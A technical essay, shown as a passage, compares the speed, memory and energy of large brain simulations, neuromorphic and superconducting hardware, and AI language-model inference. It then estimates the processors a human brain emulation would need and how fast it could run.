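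| 2023 | Same | Same | Same | 1 GPU | 3.7 |
| 2023 | Same | Same | Same | 35 reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) | 20 |
| 2024 | Whole human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| 2025 | 32 areas of macaque visual cortex | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 1/15 |
| 2026 | 1 mm² of cortex | 77,169 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 |

Large simulations have become much faster. The network that RIKEN (2013) ran on Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. Eleven years later, a network with 50 times as many neurons and nearly five times as many synapses took about one minute. Some of the progress came from software. According to JARA's *Ready for Exascale*, a network of 520 million neurons on a German supercomputer took 28.5 minutes per second of brain time before better data structures sped up such runs.

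### One square millimetre of cortex

Most of the table's rows are for the same model, which the neuroscientists Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex, in four layers, each with excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The average neuron has 3,880 synapses. Its connection statistics come from rats and cats, but the individual pairs of connected neurons are random.

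*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model became a standard speed test. At first, one second of activity took several minutes to simulate. In 2018, SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine designed for real time, still ran the model 20 times slower than real time. A year later it reached real time with the same type of chip, because programmers had found a better way to divide the work. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary processors in a recent server ran the model faster than real time.

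Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues set the current record in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). They used four chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has its own 624 kilobytes of fast memory, so the machine never fetches synapse data from external memory.

The program arranges the cores in a grid, with a row for each group of sending neurons and a column for each group of receiving neurons. The core where a row and a column cross stores the synapses between those two groups. When a neuron fires, the program sends the neuron's number to every core in its row. Those cores look up the neuron's synapses and add their strengths to the inputs of the receiving neurons, allowing for each synapse's delay. The program then sums the inputs down each column and starts the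 next step.

At this speed, a day of activity takes about an hour to simulate, which would help researchers study slow processes such as learning. The field's stated goal is a 100-fold speed-up. The machine's chips alone use 13 nanojoules each time a spike reaches a synapse, roughly 17,000 to 700,000 times the 19 to 760 femtojoules that Senk and colleagues cite for the living brain.

### Why larger networks run slower

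A network a thousand times larger may run more slowly even on a thousand times as many chips, because neurons on different chips have to exchange spikes. The shortest signal delay in the Potjans–Diesmann model is 0.1 milliseconds, so the chips must exchange spikes 10,000 times for every second of brain time.

At real time, each of these steps can last 100 microseconds. At the record speed, a step lasts 4.4 microseconds, and at a speed-up of 100 it would have to last 1 microsecond. Senk and colleagues note that a message between two computers takes about 5 microseconds over an older InfiniBand network and 0.5 over a modern one. Starting a program on a GPU adds at least 2.5 microseconds. GeNN, a widely used GPU simulator, starts four programs per step, so it can't run this model more than about ten times faster than real time.

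Schöfmann and colleagues directly measured how much communication slows the simulation. When they spread the model over eight chips instead of four, the speed-up fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6. Delivering spikes took the largest share of the time, and solving the neurons' equations the smallest. All the cores also have to wait for the slowest one. The team estimates that the average processing thread handles 2.7 synapses per step, but the busiest handles about 18.

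So using fewer chips is faster, but together they must have enough memory to hold the model. Schöfmann and colleagues store seven bytes per synapse and need at least four chips. The next larger standard models have at least ten times as many neurons. At seven bytes each, 170 trillion synapses would need more than a million of these chips.

In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran the macaque model, which covers one square millimetre from each of 32 visual areas, with one Nvidia V100 GPU per area. The simulation ran at 1/15 of life speed. In 2018, a single V100 ran the single-patch Potjans–Diesmann model at more than half of life speed. Communication between patches accounts for only part of this eightfold difference, because each macaque patch has about two and a half times as many synapses as the Potjans–Diesmann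 model and the two runs used different software.

Golosio and colleagues also expect that their method could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly a human cortex, on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (10¹⁸ operations per second). Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported this as a demonstration, but the paper presents it as a projection. The team ran its test network on up to 1,024 GPUs of another machine, enough for about 230 million neurons. For larger sizes, they had four GPUs build their share of the network as if the rest existed. This shows how much memory a GPU would need and how long construction would take, but not how fast the network would run, because no spikes travel through it.

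### Human scale

The 2024 simulation at Fudan University ran faster when its neurons were less active. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) report in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* that a second of brain time took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times per second, 79 seconds at 15 times and 119 seconds at 30 times. More than quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the running time. Extrapolation from these figures suggests that a completely silent network would still take nearly 50 seconds, which means much of the running time doesn't depend on the spikes.

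Lu and colleagues put most of their effort into communication between GPUs. They placed groups of neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU. They also sorted the GPUs into groups and routed messages between groups through "bridge" GPUs, which reduced the number of separate messages to roughly its square root. The model also exchanges spikes only once per millisecond, a tenth as often as the Potjans–Diesmann model, and has no signal delays. Realistic delays would make it harder to run at the same speed.

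The figure of 47.8 trillion synapses probably counts every connection twice. Lu and colleagues give an average of 1,000 incoming connections for each of 17 billion neurons, and 100 for each of the 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum. That makes 23.9 trillion, half the published total. Each connection in the model acts through two types of receptor, which would explain the double counting. If so, the average neuron has only about 280 connections, and the model has fewer connections than a real brain by about twice the factor that the published total implies.

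Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, use the published total as given. They estimate that the model has about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of an exascale machine's computing power. They conclude that today's largest computers are nearly able to model every synapse, and that the next difficulty will be complexity. Learning, dendrites and synapses that release transmitter at random could all greatly increase the computing power needed, even with the same number of neurons.

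### A more detailed mouse cortex

A 2025 simulation of a whole mouse cortex had far fewer neurons but used biophysically detailed models of them instead of point neurons. It ran on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* gives its size as nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, or about 2,600 synapses per neuron. The team built the cortex with the Allen Institute's modelling software and solved the neurons' equations with a simulator called Neulite.

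Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, according to Dueweke, who described the project for the Allen Institute. If the simulation used all of them, each node handled about 60 neurons, while each GPU in the human-scale run handled an average of six million. This comparison exaggerates how much computing power the added detail requires, since the nodes may have had room for more neurons and the two machines are very different. Still, it shows why neuron counts alone are a poor measure of progress. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as this mouse cortex, so a similar model of it would be far beyond Fugaku's capacity.

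### What the speed figures prove

A timed run measures how fast a machine can update a given number of model neurons and deliver their spikes. It doesn't establish whether the model behaves like a brain, and the tests used so far to check this in large networks would miss many errors.

To count as accurate, a run of the Potjans–Diesmann model must match reference data on the neurons' firing rates, how regularly they fire and how closely their firing is correlated. Schöfmann and colleagues compared their results with those of NEST, an established simulator, so their test shows that two programs agree but doesn't show that either matches an animal. Senk and colleagues point out that the correlations stay the same even if every synaptic strength is replaced by the average for its type. If memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses, a network could pass the test even after losing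 all its memories. The model wasn't meant to store memories, and its speed is still a useful measure of the hardware.

Lu and colleagues compared their model with functional MRI scans of one of the authors. These scans measure blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. At rest, the model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. But the team had continually adjusted the model's synapses to follow those same signals, so the correlation mainly shows that the fitting worked.

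They then had him rate how pleasant he found a series of pictures. They gave the model the signal recorded from his primary visual cortex and let the activity spread to the rest of the simulated brain. The average correlation fell to 0.53, and to about 0.35 in the brainstem. They predicted his ratings over 30 trials from the model's activity with a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Some of this accuracy may have come from the recorded visual signal, which could contain information about how much he liked a picture.

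The scans also can't show whether the model needs so many neurons. Lu and colleagues fitted the model using a network of 200 million neurons with 100 connections each, and found that much larger networks produced highly consistent signals. Because the test gives nearly the same result for 200 million neurons as for 86 billion, it can't show whether individual neurons or small circuits are working correctly. Each point in the scan of the cortex averages over about 830,000 model neurons.

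These speeds would therefore apply to a faithful emulation only if it needed about as much computation, memory and communication as the simplified model.

### The fruit fly

Smaller animals allow much stricter tests. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons connected as they are in a real fly. Each model neuron responds to an input according to how strong the connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the neuron.

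According to Schons, the team tested the model by sending simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons and letting the activity spread through the wiring. The resulting firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced the brain activity behind one act of feeding and one of grooming. This is better evidence than a match with a brain scan, because researchers can compare the model with individual cells.

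However, this evidence covers only a narrow range of behaviour. Most of the model brain was kept silent so that it wouldn't interfere with the feeding response, and the model did not fly, socialise or learn. A home gaming computer can run a fly-sized network of simple neurons, so computing power was not the obstacle.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a fly model with a simulated body. A body lets researchers test behaviour as well as neural activity, but it can also make a model look better than it is. If the body has its own program for walking, even a crude command from the brain can produce lifelike steps. Researchers could check for this by scrambling the brain's wiring. If the fly still walks convincingly, its walking is little evidence that the brain model is accurate.

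### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a complete map of their wiring since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. Critics of brain emulation often cite this as evidence that a scan of a human brain may not produce a digital person.

Lack of computing power can't explain the failure. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and that each neuron needs at most ten million operations per second. All 302 neurons would therefore need about 3 billion operations per second. A modern GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second could in principle do the arithmetic 30,000 times faster than real time, although the delay in starting each step would slow it down.

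Existing models reproduce some worm behaviour. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects detailed model neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment. In a test of only one behaviour, movement towards an attractant, the simulated worm followed a zigzag path like a real worm's.

The modellers reply that they lack data about how the neurons behave. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully determine how strongly they affect each other or how each one responds to its inputs. To work that out, researchers need to record the neurons' activity, which is hard to do in the worm. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and moves nearly twice that distance every second as the worm crawls, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half the neurons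 for a few minutes when the worm is held still, and less than a third when it can move freely.

This reply convincingly explains what has gone wrong so far. It also means that some larger animals might be easier to emulate than the worm. The zebrafish larva has many more neurons, but researchers can already record from nearly all of its brain, though not precisely enough to separate every spike. The Allen Institute reports estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly could be three to eight years away. A faithful zebrafish emulation built from good recordings would suggest that inadequate measurement has held back emulation of the worm, while failure despite good recordings would strengthen the critics' case.

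More recordings alone may not be enough, because different settings of a model can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend switching particular neurons on or off in experiments and checking whether the model responds as the animal does. They also say the field has no agreed standard for judging an emulation. The first shared tests measure how well a model predicts future neural activity from past activity and wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues want to add tests of behaviour and of responses to interference.

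The modellers' reply is less reassuring for human emulation, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells in large brains to remain very incomplete for the foreseeable future. Researchers would have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably in any animal.

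## Hardware that already runs faster than biology

Electronic neurons built at Heidelberg University can run 10,000 times faster than living ones. In 2024, a network of 7,712 of them went through the equivalent of more than a year of biological activity in 53 minutes. They are circuits on neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons and synapses. The AI models that now do much human intellectual work write hundreds of times faster than people speak when they run on specialised chips. The neuromorphic machines are far too small to hold a human mind, and AI models work too differently from brains for their output rate to count as a speed-up factor.

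### Neurons made of capacitors

In a digital simulation, a processor calculates each neuron's voltage. In BrainScaleS-2, Heidelberg's current chip, each neuron is a small circuit and its voltage is a real one, stored on a capacitor. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, give its equation as

C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I,

where C is the capacitance, g the leak conductance, V₀ the resting voltage and I the current from the synapses. With a threshold for spikes added, this is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, but no processor has to solve the equation, because the circuit's physics follows it.

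The voltage decays over a time of roughly C/g, which is 10 to 20 milliseconds in many living neurons. The chip has small capacitors and relatively large currents, so the same decay takes 10 to 20 microseconds and the chip runs about 1,000 times faster. The designers wanted this speed, but it also resulted from making the analogue circuits more precise. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the first BrainScaleS used large currents for this purpose, which left the circuits unable to run slowly enough to interact with the world in real time.

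Each BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons with 256 synapses each, for a total of 131,072 synapses. A synapse stores its strength in six bits, slightly more than the five or so that measurements in the hippocampus suggest. It also has a sensor that compares the timing of incoming and outgoing spikes. Two processors on the chip read these sensors and adjust the synapses while the network runs (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022, *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*). The network can therefore learn at 1,000 times biological speed, whereas the record digital simulation of cortex can't learn at all.

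Cramer and colleagues measured about 200 milliwatts for the whole chip while it classified handwritten digits. If each synapse received ten spikes per second of brain time, the chip would handle 1.3 billion synaptic events per real second and use about 150 picojoules on each. That is 200 to 8,000 times the estimated energy per event in a living brain. The comparison is rough because the digit network was less active than this, and the chip may draw more power when it is more active.

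### Why analogue chips are hard to scale

An analogue circuit can emulate only one neuron at a time, whereas a digital processor can simulate many in turn. An analogue network therefore can't have more neurons than the hardware has circuits (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026, *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*). But its neurons run at the same speed however large the network is, provided that the chips can exchange spikes in time.

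That condition is hard to meet. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* notes that the communication rate rises in proportion to the speed-up, so a network running 10,000 times faster than biology has to carry 10,000 times as many spikes per second. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a design for an air-cooled case holding 24 chips, with 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. In a four-chip prototype, a spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips. At 1,000 times biological speed, 1.3 microseconds is equivalent to 1.3 milliseconds in the brain, 13 times the shortest delay in the standard model of cortex. Researchers can slow the neurons somewhat if a network can't tolerate this delay. The reprogrammable chips that route the spikes also draw about 400 watts per case, roughly 80 times as much as the neuromorphic chips.

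The older BrainScaleS-1 avoids many of these links by leaving 384 chips joined on a single silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. It has about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. It typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, and is the machine that simulated a year in 53 minutes. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) reports running a reduced version of the Potjans–Diesmann model on BrainScaleS-1, with a tenth of the full model's neurons and less than 1% of its synapses. The neurons fired at rates similar to those in a software simulation of the same reduced network.

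The factor of 10,000 excludes setup time. Loading the network takes about a minute. After that, changing the settings and running ten seconds of brain time takes about ten seconds, so short experiments go no faster than real time. At the system's maximum power of 2 kilowatts, each synaptic event uses 12 nanojoules, almost the same as on the Graphcore chips that hold the digital speed record. Schmidt and colleagues expect the real figure to be considerably lower. The wafer also uses manufacturing technology introduced in 1999, so newer analogue chips could do much better.

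Analogue circuits also differ slightly from one another, even when they have the same design. Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, trained a conventional, non-spiking network in software to recognise digits with 97.4% accuracy. On the chip, its accuracy fell to 92.5%, mostly because of these differences. Later work recovered the loss by including the chip in the training, so that the network learned to compensate. An emulation would have less freedom to do this, because it has to reproduce the synaptic strengths of a particular brain. It would depend on calibrating each circuit. Pehle and colleagues designed their chip to calibrate its circuits in parallel, so that calibration takes no longer on a larger machine.

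### Loihi 2 and the fruit fly

Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital neuromorphic chip. Its cores calculate their neurons' voltages step by step, but each core keeps its synapses in its own memory and does most of its work only when spikes arrive. Hala Point, the largest Loihi 2 machine, holds 1,152 of these chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Intel says it supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. According to Intel, it can run its full capacity of neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster.

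These are Intel's own figures, and the company says the machine is not intended for modelling brains. The factor of 20 is consistent with the machine's other specifications. Hala Point can perform 240 trillion neuron updates per second, so at 20 times real time it can update every neuron about 10,000 times per simulated second, the usual rate for detailed timing. But its 128 billion synapses average only 111 per neuron, compared with thousands in a human brain.

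Simulating a real brain's wiring gives a better idea of what the chip can do. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) put Shiu's whole-brain model of the fruit fly, which has 50 million synapses, on 12 chips.

Fitting the wiring into memory was harder than simulating the neurons. One fly neuron receives input from 10,356 others, and each core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. Wang and colleagues first merged all the synapses between each pair of neurons, which left 15 million connections. They then made inputs of equal strength to the same neuron share one entry in memory, so that no neuron needed more than 165 entries. This method increases the number of messages per spike, and it is mainly suited to synapses that never change, so simulating a fly that learns would require more chips.

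The speed depended strongly on how active the network was. The table gives the speed-up factor for time steps of two lengths.

| Activity | Steps of 0.1 ms | Steps of 1 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Response to sugar, with 0.3% of neurons active | 19 | 81 |
| 0.5 spikes per neuron per second | 5.3 | 10 |
| 5 spikes | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 10 spikes | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 40 spikes | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The same hardware ran 81 times faster than real time when almost every neuron was silent, but about five times slower than real time when all of them were busy. Firing rates in the sugar test broadly matched those in the software simulation, and simplifications such as a cap on the strongest synapses accounted for the differences. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes the fly run as strong evidence that neuromorphic hardware is becoming able to simulate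 real wiring diagrams. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes fitting a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single ordinary reprogrammable chip.

### A human-sized Hala Point

By Intel's figures, 75 Hala Point systems would have as many neurons as a human brain, but 10¹⁴ synapses would require 781 systems. Each system occupies about a tenth of a cubic metre, assuming its six-rack-unit case is 80 centimetres deep.

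This estimate is too low, because Intel's synapse count depends on very compact storage. At 128 kilobytes per core, Hala Point's 140,544 cores have 18 gigabytes of memory, or little more than one bit for each of its 128 billion synapses. That is only possible if many synapses share the same stored values. At four bytes per synapse, a human brain needs 0.4 petabytes, which would take about 22,000 Hala Point machines.

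| | Intel's synapse count | Four bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Hala Point machines | 781 | 22,000 |
| Silicon, at 31 mm² per chip | 28 m² | 780 m² |
| Volume | 80 m³ | 2,200 m³ |
| Maximum power | 2 megawatts | 57 megawatts |

The fly simulation supports the larger estimate. It fitted about 4 million of the fly's original synapses on each chip, and at that density a human brain would need about 21,000 machines. Together they would occupy well over a million times the brain's volume and use about three million times its power.

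Such a machine probably wouldn't reach a speed-up of 20. The cores within one Hala Point can exchange 3.5 petabytes per second, but links between chips carry only 5 terabytes per second, and links between thousands of cases would add delays. The fly network barely kept up with real time at five spikes per neuron per second, even though it used only 12 chips.

An analogue version would be faster but even larger. BrainScaleS-1 has 43 million synapses per wafer, so it would need 2.3 million wafers to run a human-sized network 10,000 times faster than biology. These would contain 73,000 square metres of silicon and draw a maximum of 4.7 gigawatts. Laid side by side, the wafers would form a square 270 metres wide, too large for signals to cross in time. Stacked one centimetre apart, they would fit in a cube about ten metres wide, which is small enough but leaves no room for the support electronics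 around each wafer. Schemmel and colleagues hoped for a second-generation system with hundreds of larger wafers, which would still be thousands of times too small. The 120-chip system that Ilmberger and Schemmel propose would have only 61,000 neurons.

### Superconducting and photonic neurons

Some experimental devices are much faster than any of these chips. A Josephson junction, which is two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, emits a voltage pulse when the current through it exceeds a threshold. The pulse lasts a few picoseconds, making it several hundred million times shorter than a neuron's spike.

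Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, have used such junctions as synapses. Schneider, Donnelly and colleagues put magnetic clusters in the junction's barrier and stored the synapse's strength in the clusters' alignment (*Ultralow power artificial synapses using nanotextured magnetic Josephson junctions*, 2018). Each spike used less than 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Khan, Primavera and colleagues combined the junctions with detectors that respond to single photons (*Superconducting optoelectronic single-photon synapses*, 2022). These synapses could operate more than 10 million times per second and used about 33 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per event.

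These superconducting circuits work at a few degrees above absolute zero, where a refrigerator typically uses around a thousand joules to remove each joule of heat. Including cooling raises the 2022 figure to about 33 femtojoules, which is within the range of estimates for a living synapse but excludes the light source. Superconducting synapses might therefore run much faster than living ones on roughly the same energy per event, but only if the rest of the system were equally efficient.

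Photonic neurons signal with light and can work at room temperature. *All-optical spiking neurosynaptic networks with self-learning capabilities* (Feldmann, Youngblood and colleagues, 2019) describes a chip with four neurons and 60 synapses that learned to recognise simple patterns. Like the NIST devices, the chip shows that the components work, but not how to connect billions of them.

### The hardware behind an AI model

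An AI language model needs far less hardware than a simulated brain. DeepSeek-V3, for example, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It stores most of them in one byte each, so a copy fits in one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. The server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and can handle many users at once.

The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. At two operations per parameter, writing 100 tokens per second takes about 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. This shows that some intellectual work needs less arithmetic than that estimate, but it doesn't show that the full range of human abilities would also need less.

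Memory speed limits how fast the model can write a single answer. Each token depends on the one before, so the server has to read the active parameters again for every token. Eight H200 processors could do this at most about a thousand times per second. Specialised chips go faster by keeping the parameters next to the arithmetic circuits, much as the Graphcore chips do with synapses. Groq spreads a model over hundreds of small chips, while Cerebras uses processors the size of a wafer. Taalas builds the parameters into the circuits, so each chip can run only one model.

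In May 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured how fast several providers ran Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The table compares those results with typical human rates of 150 words per minute for speaking and 238 for silent reading. The last row is Taalas's own figure from February 2026.

| Hardware and model | Tokens per second | Times speaking rate | Times reading rate |
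|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, Llama 4 Maverick | 549 | 160 | 100 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,038 | 310 | 200 |
| Cerebras, Llama 4 Maverick | 2,522 | 760 | 480 |
| Taalas, Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 | 5,100 | 3,200 |

Higher speed often means a weaker model or more hardware. Taalas's chip runs a model with only 8 billion parameters, which the company compressed, losing some quality. A Cerebras wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory, so Maverick needs at least ten wafers even at one byte per parameter. Ten wafer systems draw about 230 kilowatts, at roughly 23 kilowatts each, although they can serve several users at once.

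### Why tokens per second is not a speed of thought

An emulation's speed-up factor is measured against the brain it copies, but a language model has no such baseline. Human speech is a poor substitute because people don't think at the rate they speak. A mathematician may spend a week on a proof that takes five minutes to read aloud, and a model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning before giving a one-line answer. A model that needs ten times as many tokens as another to solve a problem has to write them ten times faster to finish in the same time.

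Training adjusts a language model's parameters to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. It doesn't copy the causes of anyone's behaviour, so language models are not emulations. None of the parameters represents a synapse in a particular brain, and running the model faster doesn't speed up any brain process.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though waiting for the outside world could slow it down. He based this on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. He also thought that the slowdown from larger models and the speedup from faster chips had so far roughly cancelled out.

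Specialised chips have since gone well past 100 times human writing speed. A fairer test is how long people and models take to do the same work equally well. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and AI agents the same research engineering problems. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times faster than the experts, and with two hours per problem the best agents scored four times as high. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. Newer models can work productively for much longer, so those scores are out of date, but the experiment shows why no single ratio describes such a system's speed, since the agents gained much less from extra time than the experts did.

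## One human emulation on present-day chips

On today's AI chips, one human emulation would need a data centre with 10,000 to 40,000 processors, and it would probably think at about the speed of a person. The processor count comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 LessWrong post cited earlier. The ideas and most of the main text are the author's, but an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the appendices. These contain the detailed budget, and the author describes them as rough estimates.

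The post's starting figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues: the operations needed per neuron and per synapse, and the total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for their detailed scenario. The later steps, from the compute needed for learning to the number of chips and their speed, are original to the post.

### From operations to processors

The post gives its estimates in H100s. An H100's tensor cores can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but they only multiply dense blocks of numbers, and a brain's wiring is sparse and irregular. Its general-purpose cores can perform 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the arithmetic alone would take about 209,000 H100s. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by xAI, would supply about half the required operations on its general-purpose cores. Zanichelli and colleagues thought Colossus might be enough, but they used the tensor-core figure.

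Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and the program reads every synapse 10,000 times per second, it must read 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. One H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so the emulation would need about nine million H100s. The author assumes that better use of nearby memory could reduce that number about tenfold.

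Existing simulators avoid most of this work. NEST updates neurons every 0.1 milliseconds but updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, according to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021). Between spikes, a synapse's current and resource pool follow known exponential curves, so the program can calculate their new values when the next spike arrives. The post estimates that updating a synapse this way takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 per second for constant updating. If neurons fire once per second on average, the synapses need 800 times fewer operations.

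| | Updating every step (FLOP/s) | Event-driven (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Neurons | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Total | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The total arithmetic falls only about 44-fold, because the voltages in Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously and the program still has to update them at every step. The neurons' share of the arithmetic rises from 2% to about 95%. After accounting for finding scattered synapses and delivering spikes between chips, the author expects a 10- to 50-fold saving. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the saving shrinks in dense networks with high firing rates, where tracking the events adds overhead.

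### Memory sets the number of chips

Event-driven simulation doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the machine has to store idle synapses too. The post allows 32 bytes per synapse for an emulation that can learn, or about 5 petabytes in total. Storing some of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 lowers this to 3.5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need about 44,000 H100s, which the post rounds to 40,000.

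The lower estimates of 20,000 and 10,000 H100s assume that the emulation can work without many of its synapses. Synaptic strengths are very uneven, so the author suggests deleting the weakest 50% to 90%, but notes that nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations. At $2 per processor-hour, the three estimates would cost roughly $80,000, $40,000 and $20,000 an hour.

The highest estimate has the best support, but it may still be too low. If the variables involved in learning need full precision, the total rises to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 H100s. An independent estimate based on a network that Golosio and colleagues ran on up to 1,024 GPUs is similar. They fit 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte GPU, or about 25 bytes per synapse including everything else in memory. At that density, 170 trillion synapses would need 54,000 H100s.

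Some large simulations save memory as Izhikevich's did, by regenerating synapses instead of storing them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program can regenerate synapses from a random seed each time a neuron fires, which cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount in a test on a small part of the brain. This works because the synapses are random and never change. An emulation's synapses come from a particular brain and change as it learns, so no seed would reproduce them.

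A single machine already has enough memory for one emulation. The post's middle estimate assumes 2 petabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has over 5.4 petabytes of the fast memory used in GPUs. Newer GPUs with 288 gigabytes each would reduce the number of chips needed, since about 7,000 of them could hold 2 petabytes.

### The ceiling of five times real time

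The post limits the emulation to about five times human speed. At a speed-up factor of N, each 0.1-millisecond step of brain time has to finish in 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 H100s, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, and the chip can perform 1.3 × 10¹⁴ half-precision operations per second, so the arithmetic for one step takes

4.3 × 10⁶ × 345 / (1.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 11 microseconds.

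At ten times real time, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. At five times real time, a step can last 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication.

Those 9 microseconds are not enough by the post's figures. Each time a spike reaches a synapse, the chip reads and writes a total of about 64 bytes. If each neuron spikes once per second, running 170 trillion synapses in real time requires 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second. The 20,000 chips can move at most 60 petabytes per second, and the author expects scattered reads and writes to achieve only 10% to 30% of that. The emulation would then run at 0.5 to 1.7 times real time. Deleting enough synapses to reach the post's 2 petabytes would raise the speed to between 1 and 3 times real time, and a higher firing rate would lower it.

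The arithmetic could also take longer than 11 microseconds, because that figure assumes every chip works at its theoretical peak. The run that Feng and colleagues describe sustained about 1.1% of its machine's peak. Its simple neurons need little arithmetic for each memory access, so a model with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons should reach a higher percentage, but probably not close to 100%. For this number of chips, real time is a more realistic estimate than five times real time. Even that would be a large advance on the 2024 human-scale simulation, which used much simpler neurons and ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

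### How often processors must exchange spikes

The author assumes that all the processors synchronise after every step. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a network round trip, so the author concludes that the emulation could not run faster on any number of chips.

The processors need to exchange spikes only once per shortest delay in the network, because a spike has no effect until it arrives. NEST works this way, but in practice it often makes no difference. The shortest delay in the standard model of cortex is a single step, and *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) gives the same figure for the macaque model, so NEST has to exchange spikes at every step in both.

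However, most delays are much longer than the shortest. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, they average 75.7 steps and range from 1 to 354. The program sends urgent spikes immediately and sends the others early, while the processors are still computing. Putting neighbouring neurons on the same chip would leave fewer urgent spikes to send, but some would remain because some neighbours would still be on different chips.

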